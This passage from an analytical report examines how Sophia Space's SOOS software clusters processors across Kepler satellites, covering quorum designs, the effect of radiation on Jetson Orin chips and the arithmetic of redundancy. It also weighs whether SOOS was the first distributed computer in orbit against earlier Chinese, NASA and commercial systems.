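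A satellite can stay connected after losing one laser link, because a closed ring offers two routes between any two satellites and Kepler's network can reroute data. If the link between two neighbors failed, their messages could go around the other side of the ring, over eight links instead of one, in about 128 milliseconds plus the time each satellite takes to pass them on. That is slow, but fast enough to keep the cluster together if Kepler allows SOOS's traffic to take that route. Splitting the cluster would then take a second broken link somewhere in the ring, or a fault that disables all of a satellite's terminals at once.

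Those faults are plausible. A perfect beam from an 80-millimeter telescope, the size Kepler offers its customers, is only 100 to 200 meters wide when it reaches the neighboring satellite, so the terminal has to keep it pointed to within about a thousandth of a degree. A satellite that briefly loses its orientation, or switches to a low-power mode to protect itself, may drop all its links.

### Ways to break the tie

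Engineers on the ground face the same problem when they spread a database over two buildings, and they have several well-established solutions. The solutions differ mainly in which satellite can keep working after a failure.

| Arrangement | Votes needed | If the satellites lose contact with each other | If one satellite fails entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six voting members, three on each satellite | 4 of 6 | Neither can make changes | The other cannot make changes |
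| Five voting members, three on one satellite and two on the other | 3 of 5 | The satellite with three continues | The other continues only if it has three |
| Seven voting members, three on each satellite and one elsewhere | 4 of 7 | One continues, with the help of the seventh | The other continues, with the help of the seventh |
| Two separate clusters of three | 2 of 3 in each | Both continue | The other continues |

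The simplest solution is to take away the sixth processor's vote. It can still run applications without holding a copy of the database. This doesn't make the cluster less reliable, because a group of five can lose two members and keep its majority, just like a group of six. Changes are also faster when the leader is on the satellite with three votes, because it can get a majority without waiting for the laser link. But if that satellite fails, the other cannot make changes, even if all its processors are healthy.

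Adding a seventh voting member as a tie-breaker removes this weakness. It needs very little computing power, since it only stores the records and votes. Sophia Space could put it on the ground, where it would be cheap and easy to repair, or on a third Kepler satellite, which would mean renting another processor. A tie-breaker on the ground helps only if at least one satellite can reach it. The failure that separates the satellites may also cut one of them off from the ground, but the other can continue with the tie-breaker's vote. If both satellites lose contact with each other and with the tie-breaker, neither can make changes.

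With seven members, each change needs a vote from outside the leader's satellite, so it takes at least 32 milliseconds if that vote comes from a neighbor. That is slow for a cluster in a single building. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass than in space, so a fiber cable of roughly 3,200 kilometers has the same delay, and operators do run etcd over such distances, usually after adjusting its settings. A delay of 32 milliseconds per change would not noticeably slow a cluster that starts a few jobs a minute.

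The last solution is to give up the single set of records. Each satellite then has its own cluster of three processors, which needs two votes to make a change and can lose one of them. A separate program above the clusters assigns each job to a satellite. Zhao and colleagues describe the same division on the ground, where the open-source system Karmada monitors several Kubernetes clusters and deploys containers across them.

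Separate clusters can end up running duplicate jobs. If the second satellite stops responding, the coordinating program may treat it as failed and restart its jobs on the first. But the second satellite may still be running those jobs if only the link has failed. A second ship finder searching the same image wastes electricity and produces the same list again, while two copies of a program that points a camera could send it contradictory commands.

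A common safeguard is a lease, a permission to run that expires unless the coordinator renews it. If the lease lasts two minutes, the camera program on the second satellite stops itself after two minutes without a renewal, and the coordinator waits a little longer than that before starting a new copy. Neither satellite needs a message from the other to do this safely. However, when the second satellite really has failed, there may be no copy running for up to about two minutes.

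Sophia Space has not published which arrangement it uses, but two separate clusters seem most likely. According to Mediasat, each copy of SOOS has information about the others on its own local network, and the software repeated its entire setup procedure on the second satellite instead of adding three processors to the group on the first. Groups of three also make sense for voting, since they are the smallest that can lose a member and still have a majority. Mediasat describes the result as a "single network", which doesn't rule this out, because two clusters can share a network and still keep separate records.

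### Handovers in larger constellations

Researchers have published stronger objections to running ordinary Kubernetes in orbit, but they mostly studied constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites controlled from the ground. Zhao and colleagues built KubeSpace to prevent the interruptions that occur in such constellations at each handover between control stations.

They first measured an ordinary handover in easy conditions, on a wired network with a round trip of less than a millisecond. The only application, a small web server, was unavailable for 9.7 seconds. Stopping it, cleaning up and joining the new cluster took about 5.7 seconds of that. The computer was invisible to the control plane for about 4.5 seconds. In their simulated Starlink, each of a satellite's 28 daily handovers took about 8.35 seconds.

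KubeSpace keeps the web server running by preparing the new control station before the old one gives up control. The old station first copies the satellite's records to the new one, so the new station doesn't treat the satellite as new and restart its programs. The satellite's kubelet connects to the new station while its old connection still works, then switches over. Each satellite already carries every station's security certificates and calculates from its own orbit when to switch. To avoid switching back and forth between two stations at similar distances, it waits until the new one is closer by a set margin.

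In a simulation of a full day, KubeSpace reduced the average time a satellite took to report its status to 240 milliseconds, from 591 with Krios, or by 59%. Much of the improvement probably comes from shorter distances, because KubeSpace had ten control stations and Krios had one. Karmada had the same ten stations, so comparing it with KubeSpace is a better test of the design. A test web service was down for an average of 1,076 seconds per satellite per day with Karmada but stayed up throughout with KubeSpace.

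Faster reporting made less difference when a program had to move from an overloaded satellite to its neighbor. KubeSpace was only about 12% quicker than Krios at this, because starting the container took around four seconds with either system. Sophia Space would run into the same limit, since saving a few hundred milliseconds in the control plane matters little if a program then takes several seconds to start.

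SOOS avoids handovers if its control plane is on the satellites, as it appears to be. Even a control plane on the ground would be easier to run with Kepler's ring than with Starlink. In a ring of nine, no satellite is more than four links from any other, so a signal from the farthest one takes about 64 milliseconds to reach the satellite above the ground station, plus a few more to come down. A different satellite moves into that position roughly every 11 minutes, but Kepler's network can reroute the signal. The satellites can all stay in the same Kubernetes cluster, under the same control station, so their programs don't need to stop.

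### Out-of-date information

Zhang and colleagues tested a different weakness. Their proposed system, YUHENG-OS, manages satellites in low, medium and geostationary orbits, and they compared it with Kubernetes in simulations of 600 to 6,000 satellites. They kept total computing power constant, so each satellite had less as the network grew. Up to 4,000 image-processing tasks arrived, some of them urgent, and the score gave priority tasks more weight.

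In the largest network, the control centers' information under Kubernetes was 48 seconds out of date on average. If the simulation divided the computing power evenly, each of the 6,000 satellites could process half a gigabyte per second and finish a 5-gigabyte task in about ten seconds. A satellite listed as idle might therefore have started and finished several tasks since its last report. Zhang and colleagues attribute 82% of Kubernetes' failed tasks to this delay.

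With YUHENG-OS, the information was five seconds out of date. Satellites in higher orbits, which stay in view of each lower satellite for longer, collect the reports. Each satellite reports quickly changing values, such as free processing power, more often than stable ones. The system also plans routine jobs in advance, handles urgent ones separately and reserves time on the links as well as on the processors. At the largest scale, it scored 98% higher than Kubernetes for completed tasks.

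The paper is inconsistent about one of its headline figures. The abstract says that YUHENG-OS cut the delay in information by 71%, but a fall from 48 to 5 seconds is about 90%. The results section gives 71% as the reduction in the share of failures caused by out-of-date information. These results come from a simulation that the system's designers built, and no constellation in orbit today has the mix of satellites they assumed.

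### Which objections apply to Kepler's ring

Scattered computing power, the first problem Zhang and colleagues raise, hardly matters here. Kepler has only 40 modules and SOOS used six, so a list of what each module is doing fits in a few kilobytes. An extra 16 milliseconds makes no practical difference to heartbeats sent every ten seconds, and a delay anywhere near 48 seconds shouldn't occur unless the link fails.

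Short contact windows are a serious obstacle for satellites that communicate directly with the ground for a few minutes per pass. They matter much less between neighbors in Kepler's ring, which are always in view of each other.

The objection that does apply is that Kubernetes' standard scheduler ignores how fast the connection between two nodes is and how much of its capacity other users need. Given six apparently equal processors, it could place two programs that constantly exchange data on different satellites, which would add 32 milliseconds to every request. It could also send a job to the second satellite when the 5 gigabytes of images it needs are on the first. Operators can prevent much of this by labeling each node with the name of its satellite and configuring the scheduler to keep related programs together. This takes little work for two satellites, but thousands of satellites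 with links that change by the minute would need the kind of planning that Zhang and colleagues propose.

Kepler's expansion could bring back the problem of contact windows. According to SpaceNews, the company plans a second ring almost perpendicular to the first. Both rings would pass near the poles, so a given pair of satellites in different rings would have a direct line of sight only around there, twice per orbit, for at most about 20 minutes each time. For the rest of the orbit, data between them would have to take a longer route through other satellites. If SOOS spread one cluster over both rings, the delay between its nodes would keep changing, and two programs that the scheduler had placed on neighboring satellites would be far apart half an hour later.

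## What triple redundancy can and cannot protect against

Sophia Space advertises "triple redundancy" in its November release without defining it. In ServerNews' *Sophia Space запустила на спутниках Kepler ПО для орбитальных вычислений*, the phrase means three copies of the operating system. Mediasat mentions triple redundancy right after saying that SOOS ran on three of the four processors on each satellite. Engineers use the phrase for several arrangements that protect against different faults and use very different amounts of computing power.

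### Voting, failover and spares

A University of Hawaii textbook describes triple modular redundancy as three processors that receive the same inputs, do the same work and vote on the answer. If two processors find five ships in an image and the third finds four, the system accepts five. It continues without a pause, and nobody needs to know what went wrong. However, it needs three processors to do the work of one.

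Failover needs less computing power than triple redundancy. Each processor runs its own jobs and a copy of the management software. When one stops, the others take over its jobs. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried this in orbit on ESA's OPS-SAT. In DLR's *Smartphone technology provides satellites with increased computing power* (2022), project manager Daniel Lüdtke describes software that moves programs off a faulty processor, restarts the processor and returns it to the group. The jobs pause during the switch, and the remaining processors need spare capacity to run them. If two processors must be able to do the work of three, each of the three can normally be only two-thirds busy.

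A spare does no work until another processor breaks. The others can then run at full load, at the cost of one idle processor. For a Kepler satellite with four processors, the choices compare as follows:

| Use of the four processors | Useful work, in processors |
|---|---|
| All four work, with no redundancy | 4 |
| Three work at full load and the fourth is a spare | 3 |
| Three share the work with room for one failure, and the fourth is a spare | 2 |
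| Three do the same work and vote, and the fourth is a spare | 1 |

The public descriptions of SOOS are consistent with failover with a spare, since each copy keeps track of the others and the fourth processor is held in reserve. Neither Sophia Space nor DeMillo mentions processors comparing their answers, and Kubernetes doesn't do this by itself. If SOOS runs its control plane on three processors, they vote on the cluster's records but not on what the programs compute.

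A customer could still add voting. Kubernetes can run three copies of a ship-detection program on three different processors, and the customer would need only a small extra program to compare the results. However, this would use three GPUs to do the work of one.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each of the three processors gives the right answer with probability R, independently of the others. All three are right with probability R³. Exactly two are right with probability 3R²(1 − R), since any of the three could be the wrong one. The vote succeeds in both cases, so its reliability is the sum, 3R² − 2R³.

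If each processor has reliability R = 0.9, then 3R² − 2R³ = 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 = 0.972. Failover needs only one working processor out of three, so its reliability is 1 − (1 − R)³ if the software detects every failure.

| One processor (R) | Two-out-of-three vote | Failover, if the software notices every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.999999 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
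| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.784 |

Failover looks better in every row of the table, but those results hold only if errors are noticed. A wrong answer that nobody notices doesn't trigger a failover, so the customer gets only the reliability of a single processor.

Voting is more likely to give a wrong answer than a single processor when R, the chance that each processor answers correctly, is below one half. The formula is slightly pessimistic here, because two faulty processors may give different wrong answers, and their disagreement serves as a warning. No one would launch a processor with such a low R, but R can also stand for the chance that a processor still works after several years. If each has a 10% chance of breaking permanently in any year, R falls below one half after about six and a half years. After ten years, a single processor has a 35% chance of still working, while a group that needs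 two out of three has a 28% chance. A long mission therefore needs spares, or software that stops requiring a majority once processors have broken permanently.

The program that counts the votes can fail too. If it runs on a processor with a reliability of 0.99, the 0.9997 in the table falls to 0.9897, slightly worse than having no vote. In practice, the count takes far less time than the work, so a particle is much less likely to disturb it.

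### What radiation does to a Jetson

Protons and heavier particles constantly pass through satellites in low Earth orbit. Most have no effect, but occasionally one leaves enough electric charge in a chip to flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. An error in a stored image may change one pixel, an error in the tables Linux uses to manage memory can crash the machine, and an error in the middle of a calculation can change the result without any visible sign.

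Radiation can damage chips permanently. Chips degrade slowly as they absorb it, and engineers measure the absorbed dose in rads. A single heavy particle can also cause latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that may burn it out unless the power is cut quickly.

Researchers test for these effects by putting a running computer in a particle beam, which delivers years of radiation in hours. NASA tested an older module, the Jetson TX2, this way in June 2018, according to its *NVidia Jetson TX2 SEE Test Report*. The fullest results for Orin are in *Mixed Software/Hardware-based Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Rodriguez-Ferrandez, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested Orin and its predecessor, Xavier, in three campaigns with protons, one with heavy particles and one that measured the total dose the modules could absorb.

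With protons at 200 megaelectronvolts (MeV), Orin's crash cross-section was about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ square centimeters, or one crash for roughly every 14 billion protons per square centimeter. Xavier's was about 10⁻⁸, more than a hundred times larger. With heavy particles, the difference was only about fourfold.

Google's engineers estimate that a well-shielded satellite in an orbit similar to Kepler's receives about 150 rad a year, and they equate one rad with 7.9 million protons per square centimeter in their beam. On those figures, an Orin module would crash about once in 12 years and a Xavier about once a month. These rates could be several times too high or too low, because the calculation combines beams of different energies and leaves out heavy particles. But even if Orin crashed ten times as often, six modules would have a total of about five crashes a year. If the SOOS test lasted days,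 radiation probably never triggered its failover, and Sophia Space would have had to stop a processor on purpose to test it.

Total dose is a smaller worry. Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues found that powered Orin modules failed at 37,000 to 39,000 rad. In *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing* (2023), Slater, Rutherford and colleagues reported a limit of 19,000 rad for the Jetson AGX Orin, the largest model, after testing it with a proton beam and a cobalt-60 source. The results may differ because the teams tested different versions or used different criteria for failure. Even with much thinner shielding and a dose of 1,000 rad a year, a module would take 19 years to reach the lower limit. Orin also had no latch-up below a level of particle energy deposition that few particles in low Earth orbit exceed.

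### The parts around the chip

Slater and colleagues expected the weak points to be the voltage regulators and memory around the main chip. Other tests support this. *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) describes a search for the origin of crashes across the whole module of a smaller model, the Orin NX, including the peripherals. It also reports the first GPU errors that researchers traced to their source in such a test.

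Storage can be especially troublesome. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an August 2022 test in which The Aerospace Corporation exposed four solid-state drives to protons for about eight hours. A Jetson Nano attached to each drive kept writing and checking data. One drive broke permanently. Others stopped responding until someone cut and restored the power to the Jetson. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, one of the better models is expected to stop this way about once every two years.

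Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, put three kinds of small Linux computer in a proton beam in Kraków and traced 133 failures to the part of the kernel where each began. On the most modern of the three computers, about 90% of failures began in the software that handles the built-in flash storage. In three of the 133, Linux could recover only by reading from the storage that had just failed, so it remained stuck. Failures would be rarer on a satellite, because the test computers had no shielding, had their error correction turned off, and ran deliberately heavy workloads, but the kinds of failure are still informative.

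SOOS runs inside a container, so it can't switch its own computer off and on. If a module's storage locks up, SOOS can move the jobs to another processor, but Kepler's equipment has to cut the power before the module can rejoin the group. Until then, SOOS has to use the spare or run with one fewer processor.

A frozen GPU is harder to notice because the kubelet runs on the module's ordinary processor and can go on reporting that the node is healthy while the GPU does nothing. Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues wrote software to detect this by intercepting a program's calls to the GPU and tracking whether the GPU is still making progress. Developers don't have to change their programs to use it.

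### Google's chips in the beam

The Orin results cover crashes and lasting damage, but Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues give no rate for silent errors. Google has published a silent-error rate for its own AI chips. Scripps News reports that Google began testing the chips at the University of California, Davis, in February 2025, before launching four on a test satellite in October 2026.

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, describe the tests. They aimed 67 MeV protons at a Trillium chip from below, because the main heat sink on top would have blocked the beam. The chip ran memory tests, calculation tests and a complete AI model. They also tested the server that controls it. The yearly figures in this table follow from their estimate of 150 rad a year:

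| Event | Average dose per event | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error while running an AI model | 14 to 20 rad | 8 to 10 |
| Memory error that the hardware detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Server crash that begins in its memory | 400 rad | 0.4 |
| Server crash that begins in its processor | 450 rad | 0.3 |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |

Silent errors are about twice as frequent as all other errors combined. The chips are durable. The memory beside the processor began to malfunction at a cumulative dose of 2,000 rad, about 13 years' worth, and no chip failed permanently from accumulated dose at up to 15,000 rad.

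The Jetson Orin is a much smaller chip from another company, so these rates don't apply to it directly. They suggest, though, that counting crashes misses a large part of the problem.

### Wrong answers that look normal

Suppose a bit flip makes the ship finder report four ships instead of five. The program finishes normally and its container passes every health check, so Kubernetes does not restart it and the spare stays idle. Even if the container crashed a minute later and restarted, the wrong list would already have gone to the customer.

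| Fault | How the system can notice | What protects the work |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip that crashes a processor | Its heartbeats stop | Failover, a spare or voting |
| Bit flip that silently changes an answer | Another calculation or a built-in check gives a different result | Voting |
| Permanent damage to a processor | It doesn't return after a restart | A spare, or failover with less capacity |
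| Loss of the whole satellite | All its processors fall silent | A copy on another satellite |

Silent errors are rare compared with the mistakes AI models make. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate about one silent error per three million inferences, assuming one inference per second. Voting would reduce that to about one in three trillion. But a good ship-detection model might misjudge one image in a hundred, and voting would not correct those mistakes because three copies of the same model would all make them. For a ship-detection customer, tripling the cost to remove one error in three million would be a waste. Missile warning is different because a single false alarm could have very serious consequences.

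The estimate also assumes that each bit flip spoils only one answer. A flip in the stored AI model could affect every image until the program reloads the model. Scripps News reported that restarting Google's chips usually cleared such errors. SOOS could therefore restart healthy programs on a schedule, perhaps once a day, and test them every hour with an image containing a known number of ships. Both precautions would use few resources, but neither would catch an error that affects a single image.

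Running a job on two processors catches most of those errors. If the answers differ, the software can repeat the job. Hodson's *There's A Traitor Among Us* explains that NASA's Orion capsule uses pairs of processors in this way, while the rocket that launches it uses voting. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026) reports that Orion's flight software runs on eight processors in four pairs. A pair that disagrees sends nothing, which keeps a wrong command from reaching the thrusters. Using eight processors is sensible when astronauts are aboard, but excessive for a job like counting ships.

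Sophia Space may also be able to check the arithmetic without repeating it. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) presents a method that detects errors in a GPU's calculations and usually corrects them without rerunning the calculation. In a test on one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, the method corrected 59 deliberate errors exactly and repeated the calculation for one more. Sophia Space would have to adapt it to the Jetson, and it wouldn't help if the image had changed before the calculation began.

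Methods designed to catch only single-bit errors would miss many errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulator time spent introducing faults into a GPU's circuits. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors. Some numbers became infinite or invalid, which a program can easily check for, but others turned into zero, which often looks like an ordinary result.

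### What the copies have in common

All these calculations assume that processors fail independently, but three processors on one satellite share a battery, solar panels, a cooling system and the computer that steers the spacecraft. If the satellite has a 5% chance of failing during a customer's contract, adding processors can't raise the chance of success above 95%. With three processors at R = 0.9 each, the chance of success with failover is 0.999 × 0.95, or 94.9%. A fourth processor would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

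With a complete copy on each of two independent satellites, the work stops only if both fail. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so reliability rises to 99.75%. Including processor failures lowers it slightly, to 99.74%. For this customer, the second satellite improves reliability far more than the second and third processors on the first. But each satellite must hold the program and data and be able to continue alone if the link fails.

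Triple redundancy increases a satellite's heat and power use. Three busy processors produce about three times the heat of one, and an overheated satellite may have to switch off all three. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Satellite Computing*, described BUPT-1, a Chinese satellite launched in January 2023 that ran applications in containers, and listed software fault tolerance among the tasks for future operating systems. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Enigma of Satellite Computing with COTS Devices*, published the first study of the heat, power use and performance of commercial computers on satellites. Their measurements on Chinese satellites showed that heat and energy were the main limits.

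Solar storms also affect every processor at once. Memon and colleagues argue that these storms undermine triple redundancy, because the number of protons can rise by orders of magnitude and crash several copies almost together. This seems less serious for Orin. By the earlier estimate, each module would crash about once every four days in a storm a thousand times as intense as normal conditions. With recovery times of minutes, a second module would rarely fail before the first was back. Memon and colleagues also object that copies sharing one kernel fail together. That applies fully to three containers on one Jetson, but SOOS puts its copies on separate modules, each of which should have its own kernel.

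Separate modules still run the same software. A programming error in SOOS could stop all six processors on both satellites at once, and self-copying would spread a faulty version as efficiently as a good one. If one percentage point of each satellite's 5% risk comes from a shared fault like this, the reliability of the pair falls from 99.75% to about 98.8%, and the chance of losing the work more than quadruples. *How NASA built Artemis II's fault tolerant computer* explains that Orion carries separately written backup flight software for this reason. Sophia Space could get much of the same protection more cheaply by updating one satellite first and leaving the other on the old version for a few weeks.

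## Whether this was the first distributed computer in orbit

According to Mediasat, DeMillo told Payload that Sophia Space believes it has built the first distributed network computer in orbit. In its press release, the company claims only the first deployment in space of SOOS, its own software. The claim was also narrower in April, when Inc. Russia (2026) wrote that running the software on six GPUs aboard two spacecraft would be the first attempt at a deployment of this kind.

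Whether DeMillo is right depends on what counts as a distributed computer. Andrew Tanenbaum and Maarten van Steen, in a standard textbook, define a distributed system as a collection of independent computers that looks to its users like a single system. That leaves open whether the computers have to be on separate satellites and whether some of them may be on the ground. DeMillo's phrase suggests five conditions:

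- The system has more than one physical computer. Simulated ones don't count.
- The computers are on more than one satellite.
- The satellites exchange data directly, without going through a ground station.
- Software manages the computers as one pool, so it decides which of them does each job.
- Outside parties can run their own applications on it.

If several computers on one spacecraft counted as a distributed computer, the claim would be wrong by decades. The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, carried five flight computers, four of which ran the same programs and checked each other's results. DLR's *Testing software for a new computer system* (2022) describes a more flexible design called ScOSA, in which several different computing nodes form a network and work as one onboard computer. The DLR test on OPS-SAT was part of this project.

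Which system was first also depends on whether a system must have done something in orbit or only been capable of it. Companies often announce a capability before reporting any use of it, and some never report any. The distinction affects SOOS too, because Sophia Space has not said that any customer's application ran in November.

### Networks that only carry messages

Iridium has relayed phone calls between satellites since 1998. Its network has 66 working satellites, each with radio links to four neighbors, so a call from a ship in the middle of the Pacific can cross several satellites before it reaches a ground station. SpaceX's Starlink relays data between thousands of satellites with lasers. SpaceX engineers said in 2020 that each batch of 60 Starlink satellites contained more than 4,000 computers running Linux.

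Both networks have many computers on many satellites with direct links between them. Each arguably even behaves like one system, because it keeps finding new paths for its traffic as the satellites move, without the caller noticing.

The internet's routers also cooperate to find paths, but people don't usually call the internet a computer. A router does calculations only to deliver a message, which should arrive unchanged. Nobody can give Iridium a satellite image and get back a list of the ships in it. A distributed computer should be able to take a job that a customer could have run on a single machine and run it somewhere in the network. Iridium and Starlink don't offer their satellites' processors for this, so they don't meet the condition of one pool.

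This is a reasonable way to exclude them, but it also weakens Sophia Space's measure of success. The company counted its test as successful once the two satellites exchanged data, which Iridium's satellites were doing 28 years earlier. DeMillo's claim therefore has to depend on what SOOS did with the processors on the two satellites.

### Tiansuan and Satlyt: one computer in orbit

Sophia Space was not the first to use Kubernetes-family software on a satellite. Tiansuan, a Chinese research constellation, used KubeEdge, an open-source extension of Kubernetes for computers far from a data center. According to KubeEdge's *The world's first cloud-native edge computing satellite cloud-edge integrated solution is verified*, the satellite launched on 7 December 2021, almost five years before SOOS.

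The satellite and the ground shared object recognition in images. An AI model on board discarded pictures spoiled by cloud or snow, and more accurate models on the ground analyzed the rest. This saves a lot of bandwidth in southwest China, where clouds hide 80% to 90% of what a satellite photographs. The KubeEdge project reports that the arrangement cut the data sent down by 90% and made target identification in orbit over 50% more accurate. It doesn't say whether the accuracy gain is in percentage points.

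This was one job running on several computers, and engineers could update the models while the satellite was in orbit. But only the satellite's part of the system was in space, and whenever the satellite was out of range of the ground, its part of the work had to wait for the part done there. The project's later goals include a cooperative computing network in space.

Satlyt, a startup based in California and Kenya, has a business much closer to Sophia Space's. It writes software for other companies' satellites and builds none itself. UA.News' *Satlyt tests orbital computation allocation planning*, based on TechCrunch's reporting in October 2026, describes a test with the University of Houston in a NASA-funded project. Satlyt's software had to divide eight services for four users among four computers, taking into account how much computing power each had and when they could communicate. The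 software made these plans on a computer in orbit.

That was the only real computer in the test, however. The other three were simulated, so no data passed between satellites. The test also recorded when data arrived instead of how long it was delayed, a mistake that would matter more with real links. Satlyt still has to find out how several physical computers exchange information.

Satlyt plans to try shared computing between two satellites in 2027, according to Infobae's *Un ex ingeniero de Google y SpaceX recaudó 8 millones de dólares* (2026). Sophia Space therefore linked real computers in orbit before this direct competitor did. However, Satlyt has published more detail about scheduling. It has given the number of computers, users and services in its planning test, while Sophia Space has not described any job that SOOS assigned.

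### Starling and Pony Express 2

NASA's Starling mission did have several real computers in orbit. NASA launched its four small satellites in July 2023, and they exchanged data directly by radio. In an experiment called Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, which ran until May 2024, the satellites collected data on the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. The ionosphere delays GPS signals slightly, and the size of the delay shows how many electrons are along their path.

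The satellites shared their measurements, and the software on each one used them to choose which GPS signals to focus on next, without instructions from the ground. NASA describes this as the first fully distributed autonomous operation of multiple spacecraft.

The four Starling satellites divided observations among themselves, not processor time. Each ran its own software on its own computer, and none took over calculations from a busy neighbor, so strictly speaking they didn't pool their computing power. But they did exchange information, much like the "cooperative" copies of SOOS. If that is all DeMillo means by a distributed computer, Starling qualified more than two years earlier.

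Starling also carried software from outside NASA, including a navigation experiment from Stanford University. But NASA chose these experiments for the mission, and an outside company couldn't rent time on the satellites as it can on Kepler's.

Lockheed Martin launched the two Pony Express 2 satellites in March 2024 to test HiveStar, its software for connecting satellites by radio and dividing tasks among them. The company has advertised shared processing as a HiveStar feature, which would meet the condition of one pool if the two satellites actually did it in orbit. Dividing tasks does not by itself show that they shared processing, because one satellite could take a picture and another send it down while a single processor did all the computing. Pony Express 2 was also a test of Lockheed's own technology, not a service for outside customers.

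### China's Three-Body Computing Constellation

The most serious challenge to DeMillo's claim is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, led by Zhejiang Lab, a nonprofit research institute in Hangzhou. The constellation is planned to have about 1,000 satellites by 2032, and the first 12 reached orbit on 14 May 2025. Together, those 12 can perform 5 quadrillion operations per second, according to EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development*.

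TRT World's *China's three-body solution* gives the speed of their links as up to 100 gigabits per second, 40 times that of Kepler's current lasers. In the same article, Jonathan McDowell, a Harvard astronomer who tracks satellites, called the launch "the first substantial flight test of the networking part" of orbital data centers.

TRT World wrote in the week of the launch that lasers connected all 12 satellites, but it was probably describing the design. Nine months later, Xinhua's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) reported links among six. A newspaper report that Sina reposted as *建在太空的人工智能基础设施* (2026) still gave six in June, even though it also called the constellation the first to connect a whole orbit of computing satellites. Six is the safer number, and still three times as many satellites as SOOS used.

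The constellation had ten AI models aboard by February 2026 and 20 by July. Most of their published results don't require more than one satellite. In November 2025, for instance, one model found stadiums and bridges under heavy snow in an area of 189 square kilometers. Two satellites carry detectors for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from distant space, and an AI model classifies the bursts on board. But two satellites can do the same kind of work without splitting a single job between them.

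Seibo (2026), in *China tests AI satellite swarm for space-based computing*, wrote that controllers had verified "distributed computing across the constellation", which would settle the matter if accurate. However, the article closely follows Xinhua's report of three days earlier, which lists "networking" and "computing" as separate achievements, so the word "distributed" may well have been added in the rewriting.

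### The three-satellite test of 6 February 2026

Better evidence appeared in July. *China Youth Daily*'s *三体计算星座* (2026) cites Li Chao, the project's chief engineer at Zhejiang Lab, on a test that used three satellites to monitor water. It took place on 6 February 2026, more than nine months before Sophia Space's announcement. The article gives the steps in this order:

1. A satellite's instruments collected the data.
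2. A computer in orbit processed it.
3. The satellites passed data between them.
4. An AI model in orbit worked on it and picked out the important bodies of water, even though their surfaces had frozen.
5. A satellite sent the result to the ground.

There was computing before and after the transfer. If the steps ran in that order, at least two satellites must have worked on the same job, each doing its part and handing over the result. The remaining satellite may have run part of the calculation or only passed data along.

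According to its chief engineer, Zhejiang Lab did share one job among satellites. *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026) also lists the test as a success, but both reports came out of the same press tour, so this is not independent confirmation. The evidence is about as good as Sophia Space's, because in both cases the organization that ran the test described it to journalists and released no data from it.

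Li had apparently mentioned the test before. In a talk on 28 May 2026, which the Sina report covers, he called a "distributed service" on three satellites a first in China. This limited claim is striking because the same report credits the constellation with several world records. Li may have known of an earlier example abroad, or may not have checked for one.

It is harder to tell whether software managed the three satellites as one pool. In February, an engineer on the ground could have planned in advance which satellite would take the picture and which would run the model. Later reports support this possibility. A satellite launched on 24 July 2026 carries an AI model that plans tasks for one or several satellites, and Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026) describes this as the model's first trial in orbit. Li told EHangzhou the same month that having an AI model manage the entire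 network was a longer-term goal. Simpler scheduling software could have divided the work in February, but nobody has reported that it did.

The satellites also have less need to pool their processors than Kepler's do. Li says that the onboard computers can run models of up to 140 billion parameters, while the largest models aboard have 8 billion. Each satellite can therefore run any of the models by itself, and the main reason to involve a neighbor is that the neighbor has the right image, an idle processor or a ground station in view.

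Outside parties do have applications aboard. The weather satellite that joined the constellation in July carries forecasting models from Fudan University, the Shanghai Academy of Artificial Intelligence for Science and a private company in Hangzhou. Li says the team can install a model in orbit within two days. But the three organizations are partners in the project, and Zhejiang Lab neither builds nor owns the satellites, so it is hard to say who counts as an outsider. It is also unclear from the reports whether the partners' models used more than one satellite.

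Some of the lab's other partners still describe a shared computing pool as a future project. IT Home (2026) reported in September that a company also working on Three-Body plans a separate constellation, with more than 720 satellites for collecting data and more than 360 for computing. A job on any satellite could draw on the others when needed. The first satellite is due in late 2027.

### Kepler's cluster before SOOS

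Kepler Communications, Sophia Space's host, may already have had a distributed computer in orbit. When Kepler put its modules into service in March 2026, it offered customers "clustered, distributed computing models" in which jobs could spread over the ten linked satellites. The capability Kepler described meets all five conditions, and the description predates DeMillo's claim by eight months. Payload called the system a "distributed in-orbit compute network" in April, when it reported the agreement with Sophia Space.

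Kepler's announcement doesn't mention any job that ran on two satellites. Inc. Russia wrote in April that Kepler had begun testing distributed computing on its satellites, but gave no details. The term could mean one job spread over several satellites or separate jobs on each.

Another Kepler customer, Axiom Space, bought two computing payloads in April 2025 to fly on Kepler's satellites, according to Today Headline's *Kepler now offering on-orbit compute capacity, signs Axiom Space as first customer*. Axiom, which is building a commercial space station, wanted them to be the start of its own orbital data center. Converge Digest lists the collaboration among the uses of the satellites launched in January 2026. If Axiom's payloads were on two of those satellites and ran one job together before November, Axiom would have done this before Sophia Space, on the same constellation.

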